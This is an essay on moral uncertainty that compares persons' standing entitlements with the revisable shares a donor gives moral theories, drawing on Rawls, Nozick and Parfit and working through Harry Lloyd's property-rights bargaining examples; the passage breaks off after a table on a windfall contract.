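# Standing entitlements of persons and revisable shares of moral theories

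## Sharing among people and hedging among moral theories

Philosophers and economists have long studied how to divide a resource among several people who have claims to it. A newer and much smaller literature deals with one person who must spend a resource while unsure which moral theory is true. A moral theory is a general view of what makes acts right or outcomes good, such as utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Some writers in the newer literature propose that an unsure person should give each theory she takes seriously a share of her resources, and they use the vocabulary of ownership to explain how. This vocabulary raises a difficulty because people ordinarily keep their shares when others change their opinions, while theories seem not to.

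### One fund, divided twice

In one version of an example, Ruth and Omar jointly own a fund of 100 units. Ruth paid in 60 and Omar 40, and they agreed that each would decide how to spend their own contribution. Ruth favours global health charities, and Omar favours charities that fight climate change for the sake of later generations.

In the other version, a single donor owns all 100 units. She is 60 percent confident in a moral theory under which global health is by far the best use of her money, and 40 percent confident in one under which climate work is. She plans to give 60 units to health and 40 to climate. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Lloyd starts from a donor in this position and finds the 60/40 split the intuitive answer.

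Suppose a year passes before anyone spends anything, and new arguments lead everyone, including Ruth, to assign a credence of only 0.3 to the view that favours health and 0.7 to the view that favours climate.

The donor has reason to move to 30/70. She set aside 60 units for health only because she thought the theory behind it was 60 percent likely, and she no longer thinks so. If she kept to the old plan, she would spend twice as much on health as her policy now supports, and she could not name anyone who would lose something that belonged to them if she changed it. Lloyd thinks it inappropriate for a decision maker to be "governed by the dead hand of her past credences".

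Ruth still has her 60 units. They are hers because she paid them in and because she and Omar made an agreement, and the new arguments change neither fact. Now that she has changed her mind, she may well decide to send half of her money to climate work, and then her spending would match the donor's exactly. But Ruth would have moved the money herself, and she could instead have kept funding health for reasons that nobody else finds convincing. If Omar moved 30 of her units because everyone's opinion had changed, she would have a complaint against him, even though she shares the new opinion.

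### Credences, and what to do with them

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as the donor's 0.6. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply credences to moral theories as well as to facts. They imagine Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but is unsure whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. More information about bed nets would not help her. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also count partial views as theories, such as a view on whether killing is equivalent to letting die, while Lloyd uses "theory" to mean a complete and consistent set of claims about all moral matters. The 60/40 case fits both definitions.

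An agent hedges when she spreads her resources over several moral theories because she does not know which is true. A donor who gives to both health and climate for that reason is hedging, whatever the amounts. In proportional hedging, each theory's share equals the agent's credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this Proportionality and think that many people find it natural, though they admit that it suits some choices better than others. Proportionality offers no guidance to someone who must either push a man in front of a trolley or refrain. It also goes wrong when the two causes interfere with each other, as when a donor gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, paying for two efforts that cancel out. The health and climate donor has neither problem, since her fund divides smoothly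 and neither cause undoes the other.

Proportional hedging has two main rivals. One is to act on the theory in which one has most credence, a rule that, as Gustafsson notes, is disparagingly called My Favourite Theory. The other, which MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. On this rule, one weights the strength of the reasons for each option according to each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

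Kaczmarek and colleagues run the second calculation for a donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that, on each theory, a unit spent on the cause it favours is five times as choiceworthy as a unit spent on the other. If *h* of the 100 units go to health and the rest to climate, the plan scores 5*h* + (100 − *h*) = 100 + 4*h* on the first theory and 500 − 4*h* on the second. The weighted total is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when health gets everything. With credences of 0.3 and 0.7, the total becomes 380 − 1.6*h*, so the whole budget goes to climate.

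| How the 100 units go (health / climate) | At the start (0.6 / 0.4) | A year later (0.3 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar's holdings, if each backs the original cause | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Proportional hedging | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 |
| Most probable theory | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, five-to-one stakes | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

So the donor would also revise her allocation under the two rival rules, because all three rules take her present credences as input. Under either rival, this change of mind moves the whole fund. The rules respond differently to small changes. If her credence in the health theory had fallen only to 0.55, a proportional hedger would have moved 5 units, while a follower of either rival would have moved none.

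### Claims, and the people who have them

A standing entitlement is a claim to a share that persists when other people's opinions change and that others have a duty to respect. Ruth's claim to her 60 units is one example, and a worker's claim to earned wages is another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* analyzes such entitlements using the framework of Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century. A person has a *claim* when someone else has a duty to her. An employee, for example, has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them. A person has an *immunity* when others cannot alter her claims. If you own a computer, other people cannot waive, annul or transfer your claim over it. Ruth's claim obliges Omar to leave her 60 units alone. Because she also has an immunity, the units remain hers even if he changes his mind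 about global health or persuades the whole town to agree with him. The donor's case has no corresponding immunity, because she has full power to change every line of her own spending plan.

The employer's duty to pay is a *directed duty*, one owed to someone in particular. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines such a duty as one whose breach wrongs the party to whom it is owed. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), if I gleefully stamp on your carefully built sandcastle, I have done wrong, and I have also wronged *you*. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, after a breach, the person who was owed the duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. If Omar has spent 30 of Ruth's units, he owes the apology and the 30 units to Ruth, and a bystander cannot let him off.

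The donor can also do wrong. If she ignores the new arguments out of laziness and spends badly, she may wrong the people whom better spending would have helped, but it is much harder to see how she could owe the theory an apology.

### Holder, cause of change, and victim

Three questions about a share are easy to confuse: who or what holds it, what can change it, and whom the change would wrong.

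Ruth holds her share, but in the hedging case the donor holds all 100 units, and "the theory's share" is shorthand for an item in the donor's plan. Lloyd deliberately blurs this difference in his model by imagining that each theory has an agent who owns property and makes contracts, but he uses these imaginary owners to work out what one real person should do.

Ruth can change the shares by selling hers, giving it away or consenting to a new arrangement with Omar, and a court might take some of hers to pay her debts. A shift in general opinion about charities would not change them, but a shift in the donor's own opinion is enough to change the shares in her plan.

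Taking Ruth's units without her consent would ordinarily wrong her. The usual explanation is that she and Omar lead separate lives, so his gain does not compensate her for her loss. When the donor revises her plan, there is no obvious victim unless she has made someone a promise. Suppose she had promised 60 units to a malaria clinic, and the clinic had hired nurses because of that promise. Cutting the gift to 30 would then wrong the clinic. But the clinic's claim rests on the promise, and it would be just as strong if the donor had promised on a whim, with no moral theory in mind.

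An answer to one question does not settle the others. A researcher may hold a yearly grant that a committee is free to end when it loses faith in her subject. She is a person, but her share can change with the committee's opinion, and the committee does not wrong her by stopping if nobody promised her a renewal. Or the donor might put 60 units into an irrevocable trust for malaria patients. She could not recover the money if she later changed her mind, yet the theory that led her to give it would still own nothing. The patients would have the claim because she set up the trust. So a share can be fixed without anyone having been entitled to it beforehand, and a person can hold a share that others may revise.

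### Doubts from both sides

Many people suspect that persons' shares should be much more open to revision than Ruth's case suggests, and the law already treats them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an owner's immunity is qualified and may give way to the state's power of expropriation, as when the police need a computer for evidence. Taxes go further. Legislators set them partly by their views about justice, and if enough legislators came to believe a more egalitarian theory, Ruth's 60 units might become 45 without anyone having robbed her. So her share depends indirectly on other people's moral credences, and it differs less from a theory's share than the words "fixed" and "revisable" suggest. She still has some protection, because a legislature has to act through general rules and a public procedure, while the donor can revise a theory's share just by thinking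 again.

This suspicion is stronger when a division is supposed to last. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, from July 2026, attacks a plan for dividing up space under which permanent holdings of galaxies would come to reflect who happened to be rich when advanced AI arrived. It proposes leaving most of space unallocated, for later generations to assign in rounds. It also suggests forbidding people to sell the shares they receive, which would fix those shares even against their holders' wishes. So someone can want persons' shares to be more open in one respect and more rigid in another.

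On the other hand, the donor may revise too readily. Credences can shift with each book one reads, and a clinic cannot hire and dismiss nurses at that pace. She may also have grounds to distrust her later self, if she expects flattery or self-interest to influence her. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that divides its money among "worldviews", imagines people with different fundamental values seeking common principles without knowing which of them will end up with outsized resources. It argues that they would probably agree that whoever does should support several worldviews and not only her own. Such an agreement might tell against recalculating the shares each time the holder of the money changed her mind. Yet Open Philanthropy also recommends spreading money widely because this makes it easier to adjust if its best-guess worldview changes, which is a reason for revision.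 A drawback of fixed shares, according to *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), is that a set sum for each cause each year leads to inconsistent relative values from one year to the next, so that some other allocation might do better by every cause at once.

These reasons for holding a theory's share steady concern the donor's judgement, the clinic's needs, or an agreement among people. None of them gives the theory a claim, and a large enough change in the evidence could outweigh most of them.

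They weigh more heavily where there is a danger of *lock-in*, which means fixing an arrangement so firmly that later people can hardly change it, or cannot change it at all. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might do this by building an AI system with the goal of enforcing a certain constitution, storing copies in several places, and reloading the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise says that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length. Lock-in goes well beyond Ruth's entitlement, which stops other people from moving her 60 units but leaves her free to give them all to Omar tomorrow.

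People might divide a very large resource, such as the matter and energy of other star systems, only once, and the division might last for millions of years. If a moral theory's share were fixed like Ruth's, everyone afterwards would be bound by the credences people held when they made the division. But each person's share would depend on whatever the most powerful party next came to believe if people's shares could be revised like the donor's plan.

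## Rawls and Nozick on the separateness of persons

Philosophers usually explain Ruth's complaint, that Omar's gain cannot make up for her loss, by appealing to the *separateness of persons*. Rawls and Nozick, who disagreed about how far a state may redistribute wealth, both used this idea to argue against utilitarianism in the 1970s. If their argument works, it may explain why a person keeps her share when other people change their minds. It may also be an objection to a donor who treats her moral theories as though they were members of a small society.

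### From one person's prudence to a whole society

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) reconstructs what he takes to be the most natural path to utilitarianism, starting from individual prudence. A person may accept a sacrifice now for a greater advantage later, and as long as her choice affects nobody else, she does well to seek the greatest balance of good over her life. Her welfare is made up of her experiences at different moments. If a society's welfare is likewise made up of the welfare of its members, it seems that the society should reason as she does and accept losses to some members whenever others gain more.

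Utilitarians have often pictured this reasoning as the work of an impartial spectator who knows all the relevant facts and sympathises with everyone equally. He imagines himself in each person's place, feels every desire as if it were his own, and prefers whatever arrangement gives the most satisfaction on balance. Rawls compares the spectator's decision to a consumer's choice of what to buy. The spectator has in effect fused many people into one, so who gets what matters only as it affects the total. Rawls therefore concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

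Rawls's verdict rests on the more general thought that "the correct regulative principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing." A society contains many people with separate systems of ends, so he sees no reason to expect that the principle of prudence for one person will be right for a society. He looks instead for principles that people would accept in a hypothetical contract without knowing their own positions.

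Rawls concedes that, for all he has shown at this stage, the parties to such a contract might choose some form of utilitarianism. His objection therefore applies only to utilitarians who argue from prudence by way of the spectator. Nor does he say that utilitarians would let Omar take Ruth's units. They can forbid it, because people who cannot rely on their holdings plan badly. But they would then be protecting Ruth's share because doing so is useful, and Rawls thinks that common sense gives rights a firmer place than that.

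### Jones, Robinson and the dentist

In a footnote, Rawls quotes a challenge from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. If it is sensible for Smart to accept pain at the dentist now to avoid a toothache later, he asks, why is it not just as sensible for him to have Jones suffer a similar pain when that is the only way to spare Robinson an equal toothache?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that making one person suffer for another's benefit is different from a person accepting suffering for his own later benefit. People go to the dentist to avoid worse suffering later, and some diet or save for old age. In each case, the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. When Jones is made to suffer so that Robinson does not, society is not likewise making a sacrifice for its own sake, because there is no social entity with a good of its own, only individual people. Someone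 has hurt Jones for Robinson's benefit, and Jones gets no good that outweighs his suffering, though "his is the only life he has."

Nozick concludes that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. Suppose a mob is burning down part of a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If his goal were to minimise violations of rights, he should punish the man, because one violation would prevent many. A side constraint forbids him to do so, however many violations by other people the punishment would prevent.

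An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection on the book, objects that nobody needs "the silly idea of a social entity" to weigh some people's losses against others' gains. They need only believe, as most people do, that a benefit to ten people is better than the same benefit to one. This objection seems right. Temkin (2009) suggests that attention to separateness may have led some philosophers to conflate compensation with moral balancing. If Jones is hurt to spare Robinson pain, Jones gets no compensation, however much pain Robinson escapes. Robinson's relief might still justify hurting Jones, and the absence of a social entity does not settle whether it does. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that the people who need help also have only one life each.

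### The argument in steps

Set out with its premises apart, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When a person accepts a loss for the sake of a larger gain to herself, she receives something that makes up for the loss.
2. When one person bears the loss and another enjoys the gain, the loser receives nothing that makes up for it.
3. No larger being lives through both the loss and the gain.
4. So the reason that justifies a trade-off within one life does not, by itself, justify a trade-off between lives.
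5. Nobody may impose an uncompensated loss on one person for the benefit of others without that person's consent.
6. So there are some trade-offs between lives that nobody may make, even when the gains exceed the losses.

The first three premises are hard to deny, and the fourth line follows from them. The fifth is a separate moral claim. A utilitarian can agree that Jones receives nothing and still hold that Robinson's relief is a good enough reason to hurt Jones.

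Someone who finds the fifth premise too strong can replace it with a weaker one. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, hold that changes in wellbeing should carry different moral weight in trade-offs between people than in trade-offs within one person's life. This limits trade-offs between people without prohibiting them. For example, a gain to Robinson might have to be twice as large as Jones's loss to justify it, while a gain to Jones himself would only have to be larger than the loss.

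Another possibility is that whoever gains must compensate whoever loses. Suppose Omar takes 30 units of Ruth's savings, uses them to earn 50, then pays her back 30. Nobody is left with an uncompensated loss. If compensation were all that the separateness of persons required, Ruth would have a claim to the value of her share but no claim to decide how it is used, and Omar could keep doing this without asking her. Nozick rules this out by requiring consent, but the dentist example does not explain why consent is required.

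### From separate lives to lasting shares

None of the six lines mentions property. To conclude that Ruth's 60 units should stay hers when opinions change, one has to add that they were hers in the first place. Suppose a stranger leaves 100 units on a doorstep that Ruth and Omar share. Their lives are as separate as before, but that doesn't determine whether the division should be 60/40 or 50/50, or whether either of them may keep anything. Separateness doesn't establish property for animals either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* point out that most animals also have separate existences, and raise the question of whether they too have rights. Nozick thinks it would matter if snapping one's fingers caused 10,000 contented cows to die, but one can accept this without believing that each cow owns a share of the pasture.

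Moving from the separateness of persons to lasting shares therefore requires a further premise about entitlement, and Nozick and Rawls supply different ones. For Nozick, the history of a holding determines who is entitled to it. Rawls says that entitlements very often derive from social institutions and the legitimate expectations those institutions create. On his account, a share lasts only as long as people could reasonably expect it to. A worker can count on wages she has already earned, but a researcher whose grant comes up for renewal each year cannot count on ten years of funding.

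Rawls uses his strongest language about permanence for the liberties of equal citizenship, not for wealth. In a just society, he writes, these liberties are "taken as settled" and are not subject to political bargaining. He is confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but says we have much less assurance about the correct distribution of wealth and authority. He therefore offers little support for fixing anyone's percentage of a fund.

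Ruth's 60 units were always going to charity. If Omar moves 30 of them from health to climate, *her* life may go no worse in any ordinary sense, and by then she even agrees with him about the merits. Saying that his gain fails to compensate her for a loss therefore does not capture her complaint very well. Nozick comes close to this difficulty when he discusses paternalism. He admits that a ban on sacrificing one person for another does not yet forbid forcing someone to do what is good for her. For that, he says, one must stress that each of these distinct individuals has a life of his own *to lead*. Ruth has this kind of complaint, because what she does with her units is part of how she leads her life, and Omar has taken a decision that belonged to her.

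Once a title exists, separateness does help to explain why it persists. Omar's change of mind gives Ruth nothing and does not make her decisions his. The facts that gave her a complaint last year still hold, whatever people now think of global health. But a title that persists may still be overridden. Brink (2023) distinguishes rights that contribute to a moral verdict, and that stronger considerations may defeat, from rights that are themselves the verdict once everything has been weighed. He suggests that the defeasible kind may be primary, since rights could not otherwise conflict with one another. Nozick leaves open whether his constraints may be violated to avert a catastrophe. If Ruth's claim is defeasible, an emergency might justify taking her 30 units, but she would still have the claim, and someone would owe her an explanation and probably repayment. When the donor's credence in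 a theory falls, the donor owes no such debt for the old allocation.

### What a utilitarian can accept

Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, complains that philosophers often make the separateness charge but rarely explain it in detail, much less argue for it. He divides it into two objections. The first is that harms and benefits to different people can't be added up to tell us how good an outcome is. Norcross considers this untenable, and it would be odd to think that five deaths are no worse than one. The second is that such sums don't determine what people may do. He argues that this objection depends on distinctions whose moral significance is rejected by almost all consequentialists (those who, like utilitarians, judge acts by the goodness of their outcomes). He concludes that separateness poses no special threat to them.

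A defender of rights can accept much of this. If rights depend on a distinction such as that between harming someone and failing to help her, that distinction needs its own defence, which the separateness of persons cannot provide. But Norcross has not thereby shown that the distinction is empty. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, examines several readings of the idea and finds none that gives grounds for rejecting aggregation. Fischer, in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks the existing readings are too weak against consequentialism, because they attack parts of the view that its defenders can amend, and proposes a stronger one. The dispute is still open, so Ruth's title should not rest on it.

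In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell, a utilitarian, takes the charge more seriously and tries to meet it. He imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has two poison victims and enough anti-venom for one. The total is the same whichever of them she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie goes badly wrong by treating the two people as *fungible*, or interchangeable means to a larger total. But he thinks a utilitarian can instead want each person's welfare separately, for that person's own sake. Such a utilitarian would be torn between the victims. If she accepted a harm to one person to bring a greater benefit to another, she would still regret the harm, because the benefit outweighs it without cancelling it.

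The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that anyone holds the view Chappell is improving on. He calls it a straw man, since aggregate wellbeing just *is* the wellbeing of all the individuals taken together. Chappell (2018) quotes and answers this objection in *Constitutive Instrumentality*. Even if Chappell is right about Connie, his revision changes what the utilitarian wants and regrets, but not how she acts. She would still move Ruth's 30 units whenever that produced more good overall. Chappell accepts that critics may go on objecting that utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts, but says they should not claim that it treats people as mere means.

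His later essay *Separate people have independent value* criticizes opponents of aggregation. It contrasts Aggregating Amy, who separately desires that each person flourish, with Generic Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible. Jim stops caring about one sufferer as soon as he finds another who is worse off, and he does not care how many people are in the worst position. Chappell argues that Amy respects the separate value of persons better than Jim does. This seems true of Jim as described, but a critic of aggregation could care about every person separately, as Amy does, and still think that a million mild headaches do not add up to a reason to let someone die. Chappell considers this view false too. He also denies that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within a life, granting only that they feel more fraught because there are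 more reasons on each side.

Brink has asked which principles of distribution the separateness of persons supports. Contractualists, who justify principles by what people could agree to, say that it requires a distribution to be acceptable to each person. But nearly every division gives somebody a complaint. Omar prefers a 50/50 split to a 60/40 one, and Ruth prefers the reverse. If each had a veto, they could not agree on a division, so "acceptable to each" must involve comparing the strength of their complaints. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a suitable contractual agreement cannot exclude aggregation, and that a utilitarianism that prioritises the worse-off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, adds that separateness raises the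 question of when to aggregate but does not answer it. He favours aggregating in some cases but not others.

If Brink is right, the separateness of persons does not even favour fixed shares over changing ones. Suppose Omar falls ill and loses his income. A principle that gives priority to the worse-off could then support moving some of Ruth's savings to him, and moving them back if their fortunes reversed. Her share would be revisable in response to changes in how people's lives were going, but a change in somebody's confidence in a moral theory would not be enough to revise it.

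### Parfit on the unity of a life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit challenges the argument in another way, by questioning whether a single life is as unified as the dentist example assumes. Parfit was a *reductionist* about personal identity. He thought that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological facts, such as the persistence of her memories, intentions and character traits, and that no deeper fact makes her the same person. These connections come in degrees, and a woman of 20 has many to herself a month later but far fewer to herself at 80.

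Parfit thought that principles of fairness in distribution might apply more widely than people think, even between the stages of one life. Imposing a hardship in childhood for an advantage in old age would then start to resemble making Jones suffer for Robinson's sake. But he thought these principles might also carry less weight, because the boundaries between people are less deep, and this would help the utilitarian.

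Shoemaker (2002), in *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles*, responds to Parfit with a moderate reductionism, on which psychological connectedness comes in degrees, both within one person and between distinct persons. A couple who have lived together for decades may share more plans with each other than either shares with their teenage self. Even so, someone in a dentist's chair today has far closer ties to the person whose toothache the drill will prevent than Jones has to Robinson, and the contrast that Nozick needs survives in most ordinary cases. Steuwer, in *One by one*, reads separateness in terms of how persons relate to one another and doubts that the metaphysics matters here at all. The dissertation *The Separateness of Persons* shares this doubt and also holds that the idea is too weak to undermine utilitarianism or to support rights.

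Lasting shares are some evidence for these doubters' view. If Ruth saves at 20 and draws a pension at 80, the fund pays her in full, however much her character has changed. Her claim depends on her contributions and the rules of the scheme, and a reductionist can accept all of this.

### Treating one chooser as a society

Rawls accused utilitarians of applying a principle made for one person to many people. A donor who treats her moral theories as citizens, each with a share that the others must respect, does the reverse by applying a principle made for many people to one. If the right principle for a thing depends on its nature, she has to show that her deliberation is like a society in the respects that matter.

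The donor's situation partly resembles those in which Rawls thinks questions of justice arise. His conditions include moderate scarcity and conflicting claims, and the donor has a scarce fund and theories that support conflicting uses of it. But Rawls is describing people who have their own plans of life and make claims on their own behalf. A theory has no plan of life, and the conflict exists only because one donor finds several theories credible.

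Rawls considers a benevolent person who asks which principles she would choose if she knew that she was about to split into all the members of society, each with separate experiences and memories. He thinks that his own principles would then look more plausible than classical utilitarianism. The donor, however, will still be one person after she has spent the money, so no part of her will have to live under the theory that did badly.

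*Three Kinds of Prioritarianism* reports that some philosophers make a similar complaint about *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They criticise it for applying within one life as well as between people. Suppose prioritarians weight wellbeing by taking its square root. Two children could each have a life at level 49, or one could have 100 and the other 4. The unequal lives contain more wellbeing in total, 104 against 98, but their weighted score is only 12 against 14, and many people would agree that the equal lives are better. Now suppose there is one child, who can have 49 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 4. The gamble is worth 52 on average, but its weighted score is 6, against 7 for the safe option, so these prioritarians would reject it even though nobody would do badly so that somebody else could do well.

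Few hedgers treat moral theories entirely as Rawls treats citizens. His principles allow economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. If a donor with credences of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 in three theories applied this rule to them, she would start by giving each theory a third of the fund. She would depart from equal thirds only if the theory she considers 99 percent likely to be false did better as a result. Proportional hedgers avoid this by giving each theory a share proportional to its credence. But citizens' claims do not depend on anyone's credences, so proportional hedgers give up the equality that made the comparison with citizens attractive.

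The donor is mistaken, then, if her only reason for the shares is fairness to the theories, because theories are not people she could treat unfairly. She may have other reasons. Rawls allowed that utilitarianism might be justified in another way, and proportional hedging might be too. For example, it has the advantage that a small change in credence moves only a little money. But this advantage concerns the quality of her decisions, so it does not justify keeping the theories' shares when a different allocation would be a better decision.

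Suppose she had set aside 40 units to restore a ruined temple on an island that nobody will ever visit, because she was 40 percent confident that beautiful buildings matter even when no one sees them. Her confidence drops to 10 percent, and she moves 30 of the units to malaria treatment. This improves some lives and makes none worse. The world has lost something of value only if the theory about beauty is true, so she has to discount the loss by her credence in that theory, which has fallen. Jones's pain needs no such discount, because he suffers whichever moral theory is correct.

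More often, people do lose when a theory's share shrinks. If the donor cuts health from 60 units to 30, some malaria patients will go without treatment, and the benefits of climate work to later generations will not make up for this in the patients' own lives. The separateness of persons applies to these patients just as much as it would if she had cut the money to buy a boat. She has reason to regret what happens to them, for their sake, and would even if she had never heard of the theory that first led her to help them.

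## Harry Lloyd's proposal to give moral theories property rights

A donor can reason as if her moral theories were people without believing that they are. She might borrow an institution that people use, such as a market, and judge it only by the advice it gives her. Lloyd does this in his 2022 working paper, which defends what he calls the Property Rights Theory. He starts from scarcity. People want more than there is, and a market deals with this by giving everyone an initial share and letting them make exchanges that benefit both sides. A morally unsure person has a similar problem, because her theories recommend more uses for her money than she can afford. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a closely related idea of bargaining among theories, which Lloyd came across only after finishing his first draft.

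### Owners who never doubt

The donor first imagines one agent for each theory in which she has any credence. Each of these *theory-agents* is certain that her theory is true and ranks outcomes as the theory does. The donor then divides her resources among them in proportion to her credences, so with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the health agent owns 60 units and the climate agent owns 40. An agent may spend her units on anything the donor could have bought, trade with the other agents, or sign contracts with them about what each will do now or later. Finally, the donor works out the equilibrium of this economy, where the agents have made every deal they want to make. She should do whatever they jointly do there.

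In the health and climate case, the agents have nothing to gain from trading, so each funds her own cause. Trade becomes useful when there is more than one thing to own. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing a career as well as a charity. On one of her theories, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. Each agent starts with some of Kathleen's savings and some of her working hours. The health agent might then sell hours to the climate agent. Kathleen would spend part of her working life on climate research and the rest writing software, and give all her money to health charities.

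The agents' certainty also matters. Suppose a donor is split evenly between two theories, T1 and T2, and can spend 100 units on goods X, Y and Z. On T1, a unit of X is worth 10, a unit of Y is worth 9 and a unit of Z is worth −10. On T2, Y is again worth 9, but the values of X and Z are reversed. If each agent bought her favourite good, the purchases would cancel out and both agents would score 0. If they agreed to buy only Y, each would score 900.

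Now an infallible oracle offers, for a fee, to reveal which theory is true. The donor would then put all her credence in that theory, and its agent would own all 100 units and score 1,000 less the fee. Each agent is sure that the oracle will name her theory, so each is willing to pay any fee below 100, and the donor should therefore pay it. One of the agents would then lose everything she owns, because what she owns depends on the donor's beliefs and not on her own. In a comment on the EA Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good, Lloyd writes that this agent would still exist afterwards and be just as certain of her theory, but would no longer receive any resources.

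### Splitting the gains from a deal

Often many deals would leave both agents better off, and the agents disagree about which one to make. Lloyd tentatively settles such disputes with a rule he calls Position Maximin. The donor lists the possible outcomes, leaving out any that some agent likes less than having no deal, and any that she could improve for one agent without making it worse for another. For each agent, she then scores every outcome by the fraction of listed outcomes that the agent considers no better than that one. The agents settle on the outcome whose lowest score is highest.

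Suppose three agents are choosing among three outcomes. The first agent ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Z, Y, X, and the third Y, X, Z. Outcome X gives the second agent a score of only 1/3, since she considers neither of the others worse. Outcome Z gives the other two agents 1/3 each for the same reason. Under Y nobody scores less than 2/3, so they choose Y. One can also picture the agents starting with only their favourites and gradually accepting more outcomes until there is one they all accept. Two agents with opposite preferences over outcomes along a line would settle on the middle.

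This rule needs only each agent's ranking of the outcomes, so it covers moral theories that rank acts without the numerical scale that better-known bargaining solutions require. An agent whose theory is more probable has an advantage because her larger endowment makes her better off if there is no deal, but the rule itself gives her no extra weight.

### Priorities: a swap of decisions

In Lloyd's example *Priorities*, a donor must spend 100 units now and another 100 later. She can spend the first 100 on goods D or E and the second 100 on E or F. She has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. If she buys *d*, *e* and *f* units of D, E and F in total, the result is worth 10*d* + 2*e* + *f* on T1 and *d* + 2*e* + 10*f* on T2.

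Each agent receives 50 units in each round. Without a contract, T1's agent first buys 50 units of D, and T2's agent buys 50 of E, which she prefers to D. In the later round, T1's agent buys 50 of E and T2's agent buys 50 of F. The totals are 50 of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, worth 500 + 200 + 50 = 750 on T1 and 50 + 200 + 500 = 750 on T2.

But T1's agent cares most about the first round and T2's agent about the later one. They can agree that both will buy D now and F later. Each theory then scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. Other contracts would also leave both better off. If all of the first 100 units went to D, T2's agent would gain as long as F got more than 56.25 of the later units. If all of the later units went to F, T1's agent would gain as long as D got more than 56.25 of the first 100. The possible deals run from one of these limits to the other, and the even swap is halfway between them.

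Suppose the donor ignores all this and spends the first 100 units on E. Lloyd thinks she should still buy 100 units of F in the later round. T1's agent "gets what she paid for" in the sense that D was the right thing to buy, even though the donor did not buy it. Ruth would not accept this. If Omar had promised to support her cause this year in return for her support next year, and then broke his promise, she could refuse to pay next year or demand his money now.

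### Risk: insurance against a windfall

In *Risk*, the donor has 100 units to spend now on G or H, and a 20 percent chance of receiving another 100 to spend on I or J. Her credence in each theory is again 0.5. The outcome is worth 2*g* + *h* + *i* − 16*j* on T1 and *g* + 2*h* − 6*i* + *j* on T2. On each theory, the good that the other agent would buy with a windfall does harm, and on T1 the harm is very large.

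Without a contract, each agent spends 50 units on her own favourite in each round. According to T1, the first round is worth 150 and the windfall would be worth 50 − 800 = −750. The windfall has a one-in-five chance of occurring, so it lowers the expected value by 150, and T1's agent expects 0. T2's agent expects 150 − 50 = 100.

T1's agent strongly wants to keep money away from J. She offers to spend her first 50 units on H if T2's agent promises to put some of her own later units into I should the windfall come. In effect, T2's agent is selling her an insurance policy. T1's agent will accept the deal if at least 64.71 of the later 100 units go to I, and T2's agent will accept it if at most 85.71 do. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, 75.21, which raises the agents' expected scores to 35.71 and 114.71.

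T1's agent is paying to prevent something that she regards as a great harm and that T2's agent was free to do. Asked about such harms, Lloyd replies that an agent who causes them gives up the payment she could have received for stopping, so she has a reason to take them into account. The questioner objects that polluters would then be paid to pollute less when they should be paying for the damage, and that an agent might threaten to do something she hardly wants to do, just to be paid not to. This seems a fair complaint about the initial division of rights. Ruth's right to use her 60 units as she likes does not include using them to poison Omar's well so that he will pay her to stop.

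### Replaying the past

Suppose that the second 100 units do arrive. Lloyd denies that the donor should then honour the contract by buying 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. The agents settled on 75.21 when the windfall was unlikely, and the donor now knows that it has come. If the agents had known from the start that it would come, T2's agent would have bargained harder, because it would have been giving up units for certain.

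| What the agents know when they sign | Least that T1's agent would accept for I | Most that T2's agent would allow | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The windfall has a 20 percent chance | 64.71 | 85.71 | 75.21 |
| The windfall is certain | 52.94 | 57.14 | 55.04 |

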